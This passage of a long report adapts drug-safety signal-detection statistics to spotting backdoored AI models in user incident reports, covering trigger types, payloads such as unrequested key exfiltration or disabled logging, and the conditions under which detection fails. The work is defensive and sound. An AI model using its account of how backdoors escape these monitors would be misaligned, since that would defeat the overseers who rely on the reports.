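Something similar happened with rofecoxib, a painkiller used mainly for arthritis and approved in 1999. More than 80 million people took it before the manufacturer withdrew it in September 2004, after a clinical trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. Many users were elderly, and heart attacks are common in old age, so a doctor treating a patient's heart attack had little reason to suspect the painkiller.

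Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, reconstructed what analysts could have seen at the time. In VigiBase, the first rofecoxib report in their heart attack category arrived only in late 2003. The ratio, calculated with shrinkage, crossed the threshold in the last quarter of 2004, after the drug had been withdrawn. Of the 2,422 heart attacks eventually reported, 93% happened before the withdrawal but were reported only after it.

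By contrast, health records covering about 30 million people in four European countries showed that, by the third quarter of 2000, the rate of heart attacks was 4.5 times as high while patients were taking rofecoxib as when they were not. Patadia and colleagues caution that their method didn't correct for other differences between the two groups, and that getting access to the records could have delayed detection by six months to a year. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) compared British patients with themselves at earlier dates, which removes fixed differences between people. They found a clear association within two years of the drug's launch.

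Patadia and colleagues used only three coded terms and may have missed reports filed under neighbouring ones, which may explain part of the delay in VigiBase. In France, serious blood clots in the arteries, including those of the heart and brain, were already over-represented in reports on rofecoxib by the end of 2001. But that analysis counted reports by the date of the clot, so some of them may have come in later.

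Heart attacks are hard to detect for other drugs too. *An MCEM Framework for Drug Safety Signal Detection and Combination* tested how well a standard Bayesian score separates true from false drug-event pairs in American reports. The score ranked a true pair above a false one about 58% of the time for heart attacks and 69% for acute kidney failure. Guessing would give 50%.

### When many models share the backdoor

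The ratios compare model X with other models, so they may not single out X if the others have the same backdoor. Several companies may have fine-tuned the same compromised open-weight model, or trained their own models on the same poisoned web pages.

Suppose no clean model ever produces the payload, and reports of it make up a share s of the reports on every affected model. Let f be the fraction of the comparison reports that concern affected models. The payload's share of the comparison reports is then f × s, and

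PRR = s ÷ (f × s) = 1/f

The PRR doesn't depend on s, so it stays the same if the backdoor fires more often on every affected model. The PRR is even lower if clean models sometimes produce the same behaviour, as the last column shows for the upload example.

| Comparison reports from affected models | PRR if clean models never upload files | PRR with the background rate in the upload example |
|---|---|---|
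| None | No finite value | 9.8 |
| 10% | 10 | 5.2 |
| 25% | 4 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.0 |

In the upload example, the PRR falls below 2 once about 44% of the comparison reports come from affected models. A popular base model and its many descendants could plausibly account for that share.

One remedy is to treat all the descendants as a single product and compare them with everything else. If the grouping is right, the PRR in the upload example goes back to 9.8. To group the models, the analyst needs to know each one's lineage, meaning the base model, training data and fine-tuning it descends from.

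### Which models to compare with

Suppose faulty code makes up 20% of the reports on coding assistants and 5% of the reports on all other models. A coding assistant with no backdoor would then have a PRR of about 4, simply because people use it to write code. Drug analysts call this confounding by indication. For example, a diabetes drug can seem to cause a complication that comes from diabetes itself. Comparing coding assistants only with one another removes the false alarm, but narrowing the comparison can cause another problem.

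But coding assistants may also share a base model. If affected models supply 10% of all comparison reports but 50% of those on coding assistants, the narrower comparison cuts the PRR for a payload without background from 10 to 2. Cutroneo and colleagues describe the same problem with cancer drugs. Heart damage from one cancer drug may stand out against the whole database but not against other cancer drugs, many of which also damage the heart.

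In Khouri's test, the ROR did worse when each drug was compared only with others in its therapeutic area, missing 86 true pairs instead of 59 and flagging 39 false ones instead of 17. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend starting with the full database and using narrower comparisons as a check, for a stated reason such as confounding by indication. That seems sensible for AI models too, at least until someone builds a reference set of known model faults for testing the alternatives.

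The choice of database can reverse a result. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Signals of interstitial lung disease with novel antineoplastic agents in ovarian cancer*, studied reports of lung damage in patients with ovarian cancer. In the American database, the cancer drug bevacizumab had an ROR of 1.51, high enough to be flagged. When they added reports from Canada and Japan, where lung damage made up a smaller share of the reports on bevacizumab than of those on other drugs, the ROR fell to 0.96. Similarly, a developer that looks only at its own reports and a regulator that pools everyone's could disagree about whether to flag the same model.

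If all current models learned the backdoor from the same public text, comparing them with each other will not reveal it, because the PRR will be 1 however often the backdoor fires. An analyst would have to compare them with older versions trained before the poisoned text appeared, and would need to have kept the reports on those versions.

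## What do Bayesian methods add when there are few reports?

Suppose one user reports that a model deleted a backup, when 0.01 such reports were expected for that model. The ratio of observed to expected reports is then 100. In the upload example, 12 reports against an expected 1.44 give a ratio of only 8.3, so a list sorted by ratio would rank the single report above the twelve.

Chance often produces single reports like this. A pair of model and event with an expected count of 0.01 has about a 1% chance of getting at least one report by accident. Among a million such pairs, about 10,000 would therefore have a ratio of 100 or more by chance alone. *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (DuMouchel, 1999) uses the US drug database as its example, a table with millions of cells, most of which held a count of 0 or 1. *openEBGM* (Canida and Ihrie, 2017) uses a small sample of US reports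 on dietary supplements, in which the pairing of unspecified vitamins with a heart function test has a ratio of 3,356 based on a single report.

Bayesian methods start from an assumption about how large such ratios usually are, called the prior, and update it with the reports to get the posterior. When there are few reports, the prior mostly determines the estimate, which stays close to 1. The prior matters less as reports accumulate.

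### The information component

The World Health Organization's programme uses a measure called the information component (IC), while the FDA uses one described further on, according to *Hypersensitivity reactions to anticancer agents*. The IC came out of an algorithm with the forbidding name of Bayesian confidence propagation neural network (BCPNN), and some papers use that name for the measure too. The formula itself is short:

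IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5)]

The expected count is the number of reports on the model times the number of reports of the event, divided by the total number of reports. For the uploads, that is 2,000 × 72 ÷ 100,000, or 1.44. The raw ratio of observed to expected reports is 12 ÷ 1.44, or 8.3. This is lower than the PRR of 9.8 because the 72 reports include model X's own 12. An IC of 0 means there are as many reports as expected, and each additional point doubles the ratio.

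Adding 0.5 to both counts hardly affects a pair with 12 reports, but it reduces 1 ÷ 0.01, which is 100, to 1.5 ÷ 0.51, or about 2.9. The choice of 0.5 is practical. *A statistical methodology for drug–drug interaction surveillance* (Norén, Sundberg and colleagues, 2007) reports that in the global database this value shrinks estimates just enough to avoid highlighting groups of fewer than three reports.

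Analysts usually decide by the lower bound of the 95% interval, IC025, and flag a pair if it is above 0. Yang and colleagues use this approximation in their study of lung damage:

IC025 = IC − 3.3 × (observed + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2 × (observed + 0.5)^(−3/2)

| Observed | Expected | Raw ratio | IC | IC025 | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 1.56 | −2.2 | No |
| 2 | 0.01 | 200 | 2.29 | −0.3 | No |
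| 3 | 0.01 | 300 | 2.78 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 12 | 1.44 | 8.3 | 2.69 | 1.7 | Yes |

The exact bound comes from the posterior for the true ratio. R Documentation's *Information component* gives this posterior as a gamma distribution, a family of curves for positive quantities such as rates, with shape observed + 0.5 and rate expected + 0.5. The exact bounds for the first and last rows are −2.24 and 1.76, so the approximation is good enough for screening.

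Under this rule, a flag requires at least three reports, however small the expected count, and three are enough only if the expected count is below about a third. In the upload example, model X would need five reports, the same number as under Evans's thresholds, so shrinkage barely raises the number of reports needed once a few reports of the event exist elsewhere.

### The gamma Poisson shrinker

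The IC uses the same prior for every database, while DuMouchel's method estimates the prior from the reports themselves. The FDA runs a later form of DuMouchel's method called the multi-item gamma Poisson shrinker (MGPS). Canida and Ihrie of the FDA describe the steps.

The analyst first works out the observed count n and the expected count E for every pair in the database, if necessary within groups such as age and sex. The model then assumes that n follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ × E, where λ is the pair's true ratio. The prior for λ is a mixture of two gamma distributions:

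λ ~ P × Gamma(α₁, β₁) + (1 − P) × Gamma(α₂, β₂)

The method fits all five values (P, α₁, β₁, α₂ and β₂) to all the counts together, so the prior reflects how common high ratios are in this database. The posterior for each pair is also a mixture of two distributions, Gamma(α₁ + n, β₁ + E) and Gamma(α₂ + n, β₂ + E), but the weight shifts toward whichever part of the prior better predicted n. The estimate is the geometric mean of this posterior, called the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM). EB05 is the posterior's fifth percentile, and a common rule flags a pair if EB05 is at least 2.

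As an invented example, suppose 90% of pairs belong to an ordinary group whose ratios cluster around 1, following Gamma(4, 4), and 10% belong to a high group whose ratios average 5 but vary widely, following Gamma(1, 0.2).

| | 1 report, 0.01 expected | 12 reports, 1.44 expected |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ratio | 100 | 8.3 |
| Chance that the pair is in the high group | 34% | 99.5% |
| EBGM | 2.1 | 7.6 |
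| EB05 | 0.55 | 4.6 |

The single report raises the chance that the pair is in the high group from 10% to 34%, which is still far too low for a flag. Shrinkage can be even stronger in real data. A plot in the FDA's white paper on data mining shows pairs with one report and a ratio of 10,000 whose EBGM is close to 1.

### Choosing between them

Much of the difference between the two methods comes from their thresholds. An IC025 above 0 means the ratio is probably above 1, while an EB05 of at least 2 means it is probably above 2. With the invented prior, model X would need nine upload reports to pass the EB05 rule, compared with five for the IC rule.

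In tests, shrinkage has shown only a modest advantage over simple ratios. The ROR and a Bayesian measure did almost equally well in Khouri's test. Canida and Ihrie cite an earlier comparison in which the PRR found more true problems than DuMouchel's model, but also more false ones. But those tests mostly covered drugs with many reports, and shrinkage matters most when there are few. The MGPS has also had successes in routine use. According to the FDA, it alone produced the first signal of fever-related seizures in young children after a 2010–11 influenza vaccine, using a threshold the analysts had set in advance.

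The IC looks like the better starting point for a new database of AI reports. Fitting five values requires a large table of counts, and Canida and Ihrie warn that the search for those values may not converge. Another reason to use simple shrinkage, according to Norén and colleagues, is that the experts who review a flag need to understand where it came from.

### When one report is all there is

Both methods treat a lone report as probable noise, which is a serious drawback when the backdoor is targeted. The trigger described earlier affects 20 people and leads to one expected report a month, while the IC needs at least three reports. The chance of having three is 58% after three months, by which time the backdoor has fired about 600 times. It rises to 94% after six months, if the model is still in use by then.

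The formulas also give every report the same weight regardless of its subject, so a report of an agent emptying a company's bank account counts as much as one about a badly formatted table.

Drug regulators deal with this by keeping lists of designated medical events. Cutroneo and colleagues describe these as rare, serious reactions often caused by drugs, such as torsade de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm disturbance. Reviewers examine each report of a listed event, even when there is no statistical signal. They check whether the timing fits, what other conditions the patient had and which tests the doctors ran. Most of this information is in the written narrative, which the FDA omits from its public files for privacy, so outside researchers may have to request it under freedom-of-information law.

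An AI list could use the same two criteria, severity and a low chance of an innocent explanation. Candidates include:

- sending passwords or access keys to an address the user never mentioned
- downloading and running a program that the task didn't call for
- transferring money or changing a password without being asked
- switching off logging or security software

Researchers have planted backdoors that cause the first three events on the list. Flawed code is too common to belong on it. A listed event can also have a cause other than a backdoor, such as malicious instructions on a web page that the agent read, so the reviewer needs the session log, which serves the same purpose as the patient narrative in a drug-safety report.

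For the 20-person trigger, the chance of at least one report in the first month is 63%, compared with 8% for three or more. Individual review could therefore start the first investigation months earlier, provided the payload is on the list and the reviewer takes the report seriously. The workload seems manageable. If one in 1,000 of the developer's 20,000 monthly reports described a listed event, reviewers would read 20 logs a month.

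### Searching reports for a trigger

Some drugs are dangerous only together. Gemfibrozil and cerivastatin both improve blood fat levels and can damage muscle. In the global database, Norén and colleagues found that rhabdomyolysis, a severe breakdown of muscle tissue, was mentioned in 0.1% of reports that listed neither drug, 4% of those that listed gemfibrozil without cerivastatin, 25% of those that listed cerivastatin without gemfibrozil, and 76% of those that listed both.

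A backdoor has the same structure, since the payload requires both the model and the trigger. An analyst could therefore treat the model as one drug and a context, such as a language or a date, as the other.

Norén's measure, Omega (Ω), compares the reports on a combination with what the two would produce if their risks simply added up. The analyst turns each share into odds and calculates:

expected odds = odds(model without context) + odds(context without model) − odds(neither)

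If the model or the context alone gives lower odds than neither, the analyst uses the odds for neither in its place. The expected share is the expected odds divided by 1 plus the expected odds. Multiplying it by the number of reports with both the model and the context gives the expected count, and then

Ω = log₂[(observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5)]

As with the IC, a lower bound above 0 is flagged. For the two drugs, the expected share is 27% and Ω is 1.47, which indicates a clear interaction. A standard logistic regression multiplies odds instead of adding them, so it predicts rhabdomyolysis in about 94% of the reports that list both drugs. The actual share is 76%, which under this model suggests that the drugs protect against each other, although doctors already knew the combination was harmful.

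The choice between adding and multiplying matters less for a backdoor, because the two give nearly the same prediction when neither part has much effect alone. For example, the uploads by model X might come from a backdoor that responds to requests in French, like one that Huang and colleagues planted.

| Reports on | Total | Uploads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, in French | 100 | 10 | 10% |
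| Model X, other languages | 1,900 | 2 | 0.11% |
| Other models, in French | 4,900 | 3 | 0.06% |
| Other models, other languages | 93,100 | 57 | 0.06% |

For model X in French, the expected count is about 0.1 and Ω is 4.1, with a lower bound of about 3. The IC had already flagged model X for uploads, but the investigator can also use Ω to decide which requests to try.

Ω is more useful when the payload is a common fault. Suppose faulty code makes up 5% of all reports, and the French backdoor adds 12 faulty-code reports for model X. Model X then has 112 of these reports in 2,000, where 100 would be normal. The PRR is 1.12 and IC025 is −0.15, so neither raises a flag. But if 17 of the 112 are among the 100 French reports, where five would be expected, Ω is 1.7 with a lower bound of about 0.85, which does raise a flag because the trigger concentrates the harm in a small part of the data.

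These methods need reports that record the context. *Review of Statistical Methodologies for Detecting Drug–Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting Systems* (Noguchi, Tachi and Teramachi, 2019) notes that when a report leaves out one of two drugs, the other appears more harmful by itself and the interaction looks weaker. If half the French reports in the upload example didn't give the language, the lower bound of Ω would fall from about 3 to about 1.5. An AI report would need fields for the date, the language, the tools in use and the app's instructions to the model, and probably for much else.

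### How reliable are interaction flags?

Drug researchers have little hard evidence on how well these methods work. Jung and Jung tested six of them on simulated reports in *A Simulation-based Comparison of Drug-drug Interaction Signal Detection Methods*, and Ω and a chi-square method performed best. On real reports, the methods disagree widely. *Verification of the “Upward Variation in the Reporting Odds Ratio Scores”* examined 3,924 drug pairs with reports of Stevens–Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. Ω flagged 712 of them, while the other methods flagged between 637 and 2,112. Noguchi and colleagues also report a test in which an additive model found 96% of interactions and a multiplicative one found 65%. But the list of "true" interactions came from another reporting ratio, so the test mainly measures which formulas agree.

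When Norén and colleagues screened the whole global database, Ω flagged 14,927 combinations of two drugs and a reaction. Half of the top 20 came from one series of 25 near-identical reports about squints, which the duplicate filter had narrowly missed. Another combination linked the painkiller Celebrex and the antidepressant Celexa to drug abuse. Those reports described pharmacists confusing the two names, which was a real safety problem but not a drug interaction, and this was clear only from reading them.

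A search for triggers would have to cover far more combinations. With 200 models, 50 kinds of event and 1,000 contexts, there would be 10 million. If each had an expected count of 0.01, about 100,000 would get at least one report by chance alone, and so a ratio of 100 or more. Ignoring single reports is a drawback of Ω, but it prevents almost all of these false alarms. Ω needs three reports, which chance produces in only one such combination in 6 million, so it would raise about two.

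Combinations with higher expected counts produce more false leads. Suppose model X has an expected count of five faulty-code reports in each of 1,000 contexts. This is possible because each report has many features and counts towards all of them. Ω would flag any context with at least 11 reports. Chance alone produces that many in 1.4% of contexts, so the analyst would get about 14 false leads for one model and one kind of fault, or about 14,000 across 50 models and 20 common faults.

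Ranking the flags helps, but less so as the search widens. Chance would produce 17 or more reports where five are expected in only about one context in 50,000, so the French backdoor would probably top the list for model X. In the wider search of a million contexts, chance would produce about 20 results at least that extreme. If the trigger needs two features at once, such as French and a certain month, 1,000 features give almost 500,000 pairs to check for each model and fault.

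An analyst can narrow down these leads by checking the strongest ones against the next month's reports, since a chance excess will rarely recur in the same context. A developer can also give the model the same tasks in French and in English and compare the results, an experiment that drug regulators could never run on patients. Neither check helps if nobody recorded the trigger. For example, the search would cover a secret string hidden in a web page only if the report included the page's text.

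## How are delayed effects detected as reports accumulate?

The calculations so far assume that all the reports have already been collected. In practice, reports arrive every day, and an analyst who checks them only once a year may find a harm a year late. Repeating the test every week can reveal the harm sooner, but each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Why weekly checks raise false alarms

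A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing is wrong. In *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, Pocock (1978) calculated how this chance grows when researchers repeat the test as results come in and stop at the first positive one. It reaches 19% with ten tests and 32% with 50, about a year of weekly checks, and keeps rising towards 100% as more tests are added. With 50 independent tests it would be 92%, but here each test reuses the earlier data, so the results tend to agree.

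Pocock's remedy is to use a stricter significance level for each test, such as about 1% for ten tests. Researchers have to set the number of tests in advance, so the method suits a trial committee that meets twice a year better than it suits weekly monitoring.

### The test used for vaccines

US vaccine surveillance uses the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which allows for continual checking. According to Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a government project that draws on electronic health records, monitors all new childhood vaccines this way. The analyst counts the events so far, works out how many to expect at the normal rate, and calculates a log-likelihood ratio (LLR):

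LLR = expected − observed + observed × ln(observed ÷ expected)

If there are no more events than expected, the LLR is 0. Otherwise, it measures how much better a raised rate explains the count than the normal rate does. The analyst raises an alarm when the LLR reaches a critical value set before surveillance begins.

Suppose earlier versions of a model led to one report of an unrequested upload every two weeks, and a new version with the same amount of use leads to more frequent reports.

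| Week | Expected so far | Observed so far | LLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 8 | 5.1 |

In week 4, the LLR is 2 − 8 + 8 × ln 4, or about 5.1. If the developer planned to watch until ten reports were expected, which takes 20 weeks here, the critical value is 3.47, so the alarm comes in week 4.

*Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (Schuemie, Bu and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple way to find the critical value. A computer simulates a million surveillance periods in which nothing is wrong and records the highest LLR in each. The critical value is the level that only 5% of these highest LLRs exceed, so it already allows for the repeated checks. With two reports expected, MaxSPRT needs seven reports to raise a signal, only one more than a single test at the 5% level would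 need.

The basic test can raise an alarm after one early event. Kulldorff and Silva found that requiring at least three events makes detection both more likely and slightly faster on average. For a harm at twice the normal rate, with surveillance lasting until 20 events are expected, the chance of detection rises from 92.1% to 93.6%. Because the test can no longer raise an alarm after only one or two events, it can use a lower critical value and still keep the chance of a false alarm at 5%.

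MaxSPRT has done well on known harms. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a trial on the records of about eight million insured Americans, in which MaxSPRT found the known risks of four of five drugs. In *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026) replayed the data from the Korean vaccination campaign month by month. The first alarm for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, would have come on 30 September 2021, with 11 cases among people aged 18 to 39 where about 1.6 were expected. The Korean authorities did not recognise the link until March 2022. However, foreign reports had already alerted Korean doctors to myocarditis, which may have led them to diagnose it more often. Jeong and colleagues also ran many tests without correcting for the number of tests.

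### Getting the expected count right

MaxSPRT treats the expected count as exact, but it rarely is. In an early trial run by the Vaccine Safety Datalink's developers, an older whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what earlier studies had suggested. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, the recorded seizure rate had changed strongly over the years, most likely because data collection had improved. The rate of reports on AI models could change in the same way if an app added a more visible "report" button.

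Schuemie and colleagues tested MaxSPRT using an influenza vaccine and outcomes it could not plausibly cause, known as negative controls. When they compared rates in vaccinated patients with the previous year's rates, MaxSPRT gave false alarms for 18% of these outcomes instead of 5%.

Late reports cause the opposite error. If only 40% of reports usually arrive within a month, an analyst who expects two reports in total should expect only 0.8 in the first month. Five reports give an LLR of 1.6 against an expected count of 2, but 5.0 against 0.8. Jeong and colleagues made this kind of correction using past delays in insurance claims. The analyst can add late reports at the next check without raising the false-alarm rate, according to *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*. Reports that are later removed, for example as duplicates, do require an adjustment.

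Like the reporting ratios, MaxSPRT is poor at detecting a payload that looks like a common fault. If the developer expects 1,000 complaints about code in the surveillance period, the test needs about 1,095 to raise an alarm.

### Finding the group that is harmed

A harm confined to a small group can disappear in the total. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, therefore check many groups at once. Their incident database collects reports from individuals about one system, such as a vaccine or a bank's loan decisions. The operator knows each group's share of everyone who uses the system. For each group, the operator tests whether

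share of reports > β × share of users

where β is a factor chosen by the operator. If a group makes up 10% of users and β is 2, the test looks for evidence that the group's long-run share of reports is above 20%.

A group can also be over-represented because its members report more readily. Dai and colleagues separate the two explanations with Bayes' rule:

share of reports ÷ share of users = relative risk × relative reporting

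Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the group's reports per case of harm, divided by the same figure for all users. If the left side is at least 1.75 and relative reporting is at most 1.25, the relative risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25, or 1.4. The operator has to defend the assumed limit of 1.25 with other evidence, since the reports alone can't confirm it.

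Dai and colleagues tried two kinds of test. One, the sequential Z-test, counts a group's reports and flags the group when the count exceeds β times its expected share by a safety margin. The strict version of the margin guarantees the false-alarm rate however few reports there are. A narrower version is only approximately valid, so the researchers required a minimum number of reports before using it to flag a group.

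The other test works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the next report will come from the group. With p for the group's share of users and λ for the size of the bet, each report multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(1 − βp) if the report comes from the group

1 − λβp if it does not

The method uses earlier reports to adjust λ, which lies between 0 and 1. If the group's true share of reports is no more than βp, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching $K is at most 1 in K. To test 29 groups with a total false-alarm risk of 10%, the operator flags a group when its gambler reaches $290.

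All the tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 first when run on the real sequence of US myocarditis reports after COVID-19 vaccination, with 29 groups by age and sex and β set at 2. The narrow Z-test would have flagged them on 22 February 2021, after 34 reports; the betting test on 23 March, after 61; and the strict Z-test on 28 March, after 69. The betting test needed 241 reports to flag boys aged 12 to 17, many of whom could not be vaccinated until May. These dates assume that someone had already thought to look at myocarditis.

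Harm was harder to detect in the mortgage data. Dai and colleagues took about 183,000 loan refusals by three large US lenders in 2019 and simulated who would report them. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy level of debt relative to income, and they divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. The table gives the average number of reports before the first alarm if everyone who was refused a loan files a report.

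| β | Narrow Z-test | Betting test | Strict Z-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 69 | 519 | 1,546 |
| 1.4 | 163 | 1,073 | 3,214 |
| 1.6 | 586 | 2,714 | 7,410 |
| 1.8 | 2,703 | 9,977 | 29,751 |

In the last row, the strict Z-test raised an alarm within 40,000 reports in only 76 of 100 trials. The first group flagged usually had a high risk, 1.6 to 1.9 times the average in these trials. But when applicants in worse financial health were more likely to report, the narrow Z-test at β = 1.6 flagged groups whose average relative risk was only 1.05. The betting test looks like the best compromise, with a β that starts low and is raised later. Dai and colleagues show that raising β during the test is statistically valid.

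### Contexts of use as groups

The groups can also be things other than people. Dai and colleagues suggest batches of a medicine, and for an AI model a group could be a language, an app or a set of tools. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the agent's standing instructions included the user's location and network address, and changing one of these fields was enough to trigger a backdoor. A developer whose app fills in such fields can count how often each value occurs to get the shares of use that the test requires.

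In the earlier French example, 17 of model X's 112 faulty-code reports came from French requests. Suppose French accounts for 5% of the model's use, and the developer tests 50 contexts with β = 1.5 and a total false-alarm risk of 5%. With the best fixed bet, the betting test would need about 210 reports, or two months of complaints, to flag French. With 1,000 contexts it would need about 300, so searching 20 times as many contexts takes less than 50% more reports. Raising β to 2 would increase the requirement for 50 contexts to about 530 reports. The actual test would be somewhat slower because it has to estimate how much to bet.

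This comparison also works when every model on the market has the same backdoor, because it compares reports about model X with how model X itself is used. The reporting condition still applies. If French-speaking programmers check their code more carefully than others, they will be over-represented in the reports even if the model behaves the same way for everyone.

### Time since first use and calendar time

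Drug analysts usually measure a reaction's delay from the first dose. In a time-to-onset analysis, they examine the distribution of these delays. An allergic reaction tends to come within hours, while damage that builds up may take months to appear. Kulldorff and Silva likewise date each case by when the patient received the drug and count only events within a set number of days afterwards.

A date-triggered model changes its behavior on a set date, however long it has been in use. The table compares a model triggered on 1 March 2027 with a hypothetical accidental fault that appears after 30 days of use, perhaps because an agent's stored notes have grown too long.

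| Installed | First failure, 30-day fault | Days since installation | First failure, date trigger | Days since installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 31 January | 30 | 1 March | 59 |
| 1 February | 3 March | 30 | 1 March | 28 |
| 20 February | 22 March | 30 | 1 March | 9 |
| 10 March | 9 April | 30 | 10 March | 0 |

Sorting failures by days since installation shows the accidental fault's pattern, but the analyst has to sort them by calendar date to see the backdoor's. An analyst who looked only at days since installation would see the backdoor failures spread over delays of 0 to 59 days and might conclude that there was no pattern. Reports therefore need both the installation date and the failure date.

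Adjusting for seasonal effects, a standard precaution in drug studies, can hide a date trigger. When Jeong and colleagues repeated their analysis with background rates for each month, two of their alarms for anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, disappeared. The adjustment makes sense for a vaccine, but in a date-triggered model the change over the calendar is the effect the analyst is looking for, so the analyst should check whether other models show the same change before removing it.

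### Finding a cluster in the calendar

MaxSPRT is poorly suited to detecting a harm that starts late, because it compares the total observed and expected reports since release. Suppose the model in the first example behaves normally for 16 weeks, with eight reports observed and eight expected. The report rate then quadruples, and the next four weeks bring eight reports instead of the expected two. The total is 16 observed reports against 10 expected, which gives an LLR of only 1.5, and surveillance ends at week 20 without an alarm. If the same four weeks had come immediately after release, the LLR would have been 5.1.

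A scan test avoids this by looking for the busiest stretch of a fixed length, such as seven days. Suppose there are 20 upload reports in 100 days, six of them within seven days. If the reports fall at random, the chance of six or more in a week chosen in advance is about 0.2%. But the analyst picked the week after seeing the data, so the relevant figure is the chance of six or more in at least one seven-day stretch, which is about 11%. Seven reports would be stronger evidence, because the chance of seven or more in at least one such stretch is about 2%.

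Scan tests suit a short burst of reports, but a change-point test works better if the backdoor keeps firing after its trigger date. The analyst tries each day as the possible start and compares the rates before and after it. If there are six reports in the first 60 days and 14 in the next 30, the data are about 270 times as likely under two separate rates as under one constant rate. Trying many start days makes it easier to find a good fit by chance, so the analyst again has to set the critical value using simulated data with no change.

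Events outside the model can distort the results of both tests. A news story about unrequested uploads could produce a sharp cluster of reports, some about failures that happened weeks earlier. Sorting reports by failure date rather than report date removes part of this problem. Comparing the cluster with the model's usage on those days also helps.

### How a model can respond to a date

A language model has no clock, and its parameters stay the same after release, so it can get information about the date only from its input. In 2024, Sara Price and colleagues trained models whose backdoors responded to news headlines from after the end of their training data. Ordinary safety training removed these backdoors fairly well in the modest-sized models they tested, a more encouraging result than that of *Sleeper Agents* the same year.

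In the later paper *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used two measures of which year models treat as the present. They asked models for the year directly, and they gave them openings such as "In 2022 there" to see whether the next word was "was" or "will". After fine-tuning, both measures gave a year close to the end of the training data. Stating a different year in the instructions changed the direct answer in 94.6% of cases but the choice of tense in only 1.7%.

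They did not test backdoors, but their results suggest what an analyst should look for. If the trigger is a stated date, failures should start on a single day, and only in apps that put the date in the prompt. If the trigger is recent news, failures should build up over days or weeks, mostly in conversations about current events. A tester can try to set off the backdoor early by writing a future date in the prompt. Finding no failures would be only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor, since a backdoor might depend on other signs of the date.

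Some backdoors might activate based on use rather than time. *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoors that stay dormant until the model has encountered the trigger a set number of times. Such a backdoor would activate earlier on heavily used copies, so the analyst would also need to sort failures by amount of use.

### When a new version replaces the old one

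If the analyst treats each version of a model as a new product, every update resets the counts to zero. Suppose a backdoor doubles the rate of upload reports, and a new version arrives every four weeks, a period in which two reports would be expected without the backdoor. According to Kulldorff and Silva's calculations, MaxSPRT has about a 26% chance of detecting the doubled rate before the next version arrives. If the analyst links five versions into one series, with ten reports expected, the chance is 69%. Testing the five versions separately would give five chances to detect the backdoor, but also a 23% chance of at least one false alarm.

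Linking helps only if the versions share the backdoor. If the latest fine-tuning introduced it, the clean record of the four earlier versions would dilute the evidence, as the 16 quiet weeks did above. Here too, lineage records show which versions to combine. An update resets the time since installation but not the calendar date, so if several versions start to fail on the same day, they probably inherited the fault from a common source or depend on the same outside service.

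A developer may also retire a model before its trigger date. The backdoor then does no harm in that version, but the clean record doesn't show whether a successor trained on the same poisoned data also has it. Copies of an open-weight model can remain in use for years after the developer stops supporting it, so someone would have to keep collecting reports on them.

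## Can missing, biased or forged reports be corrected for?

All the methods so far rely on the reports that people send in, and most people who could send a report don't. Some of the resulting errors cancel out when an analyst calculates a ratio, and others can be estimated and removed, but no correction can recover a harm that nobody noticed.

### How much goes unreported

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of the reactions found through intensive data collection never reached the ordinary reporting system. The median was 85% for studies of a particular serious reaction to a particular drug.

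The reporting rate varies too much to make up for the missing 94% by multiplying every count by about 17. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening loss of skin, of which only 4% reached the national programme. It also cites an Australian centre where 71.6% of severe skin reactions to drugs were reported. The right multiplier would be 25 in Canada and 1.4 at the Australian centre. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2017) compared American reports with the expected number of known side effects. For statins, which lower cholesterol, the share reported ranged from about 0.01% to 44%. For some other drugs it was above 100%, so either the expected number was too low or some reports described events that the drug hadn't caused.

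In 1976, Inman listed "seven deadly sins" to explain why doctors fail to report adverse drug reactions, and later researchers have extended the list. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, looked for these reasons in 65 studies. Ignorance of what to report or how came up in 86% of the studies, and lethargy, which includes lack of time, in 85%. Within those studies, an average of 38% of respondents gave ignorance as a reason and 33% gave lethargy. Other respondents believed that any drug on the market must be safe, or feared looking foolish if they reported a mere suspicion. Training increased reporting, but the effect faded.

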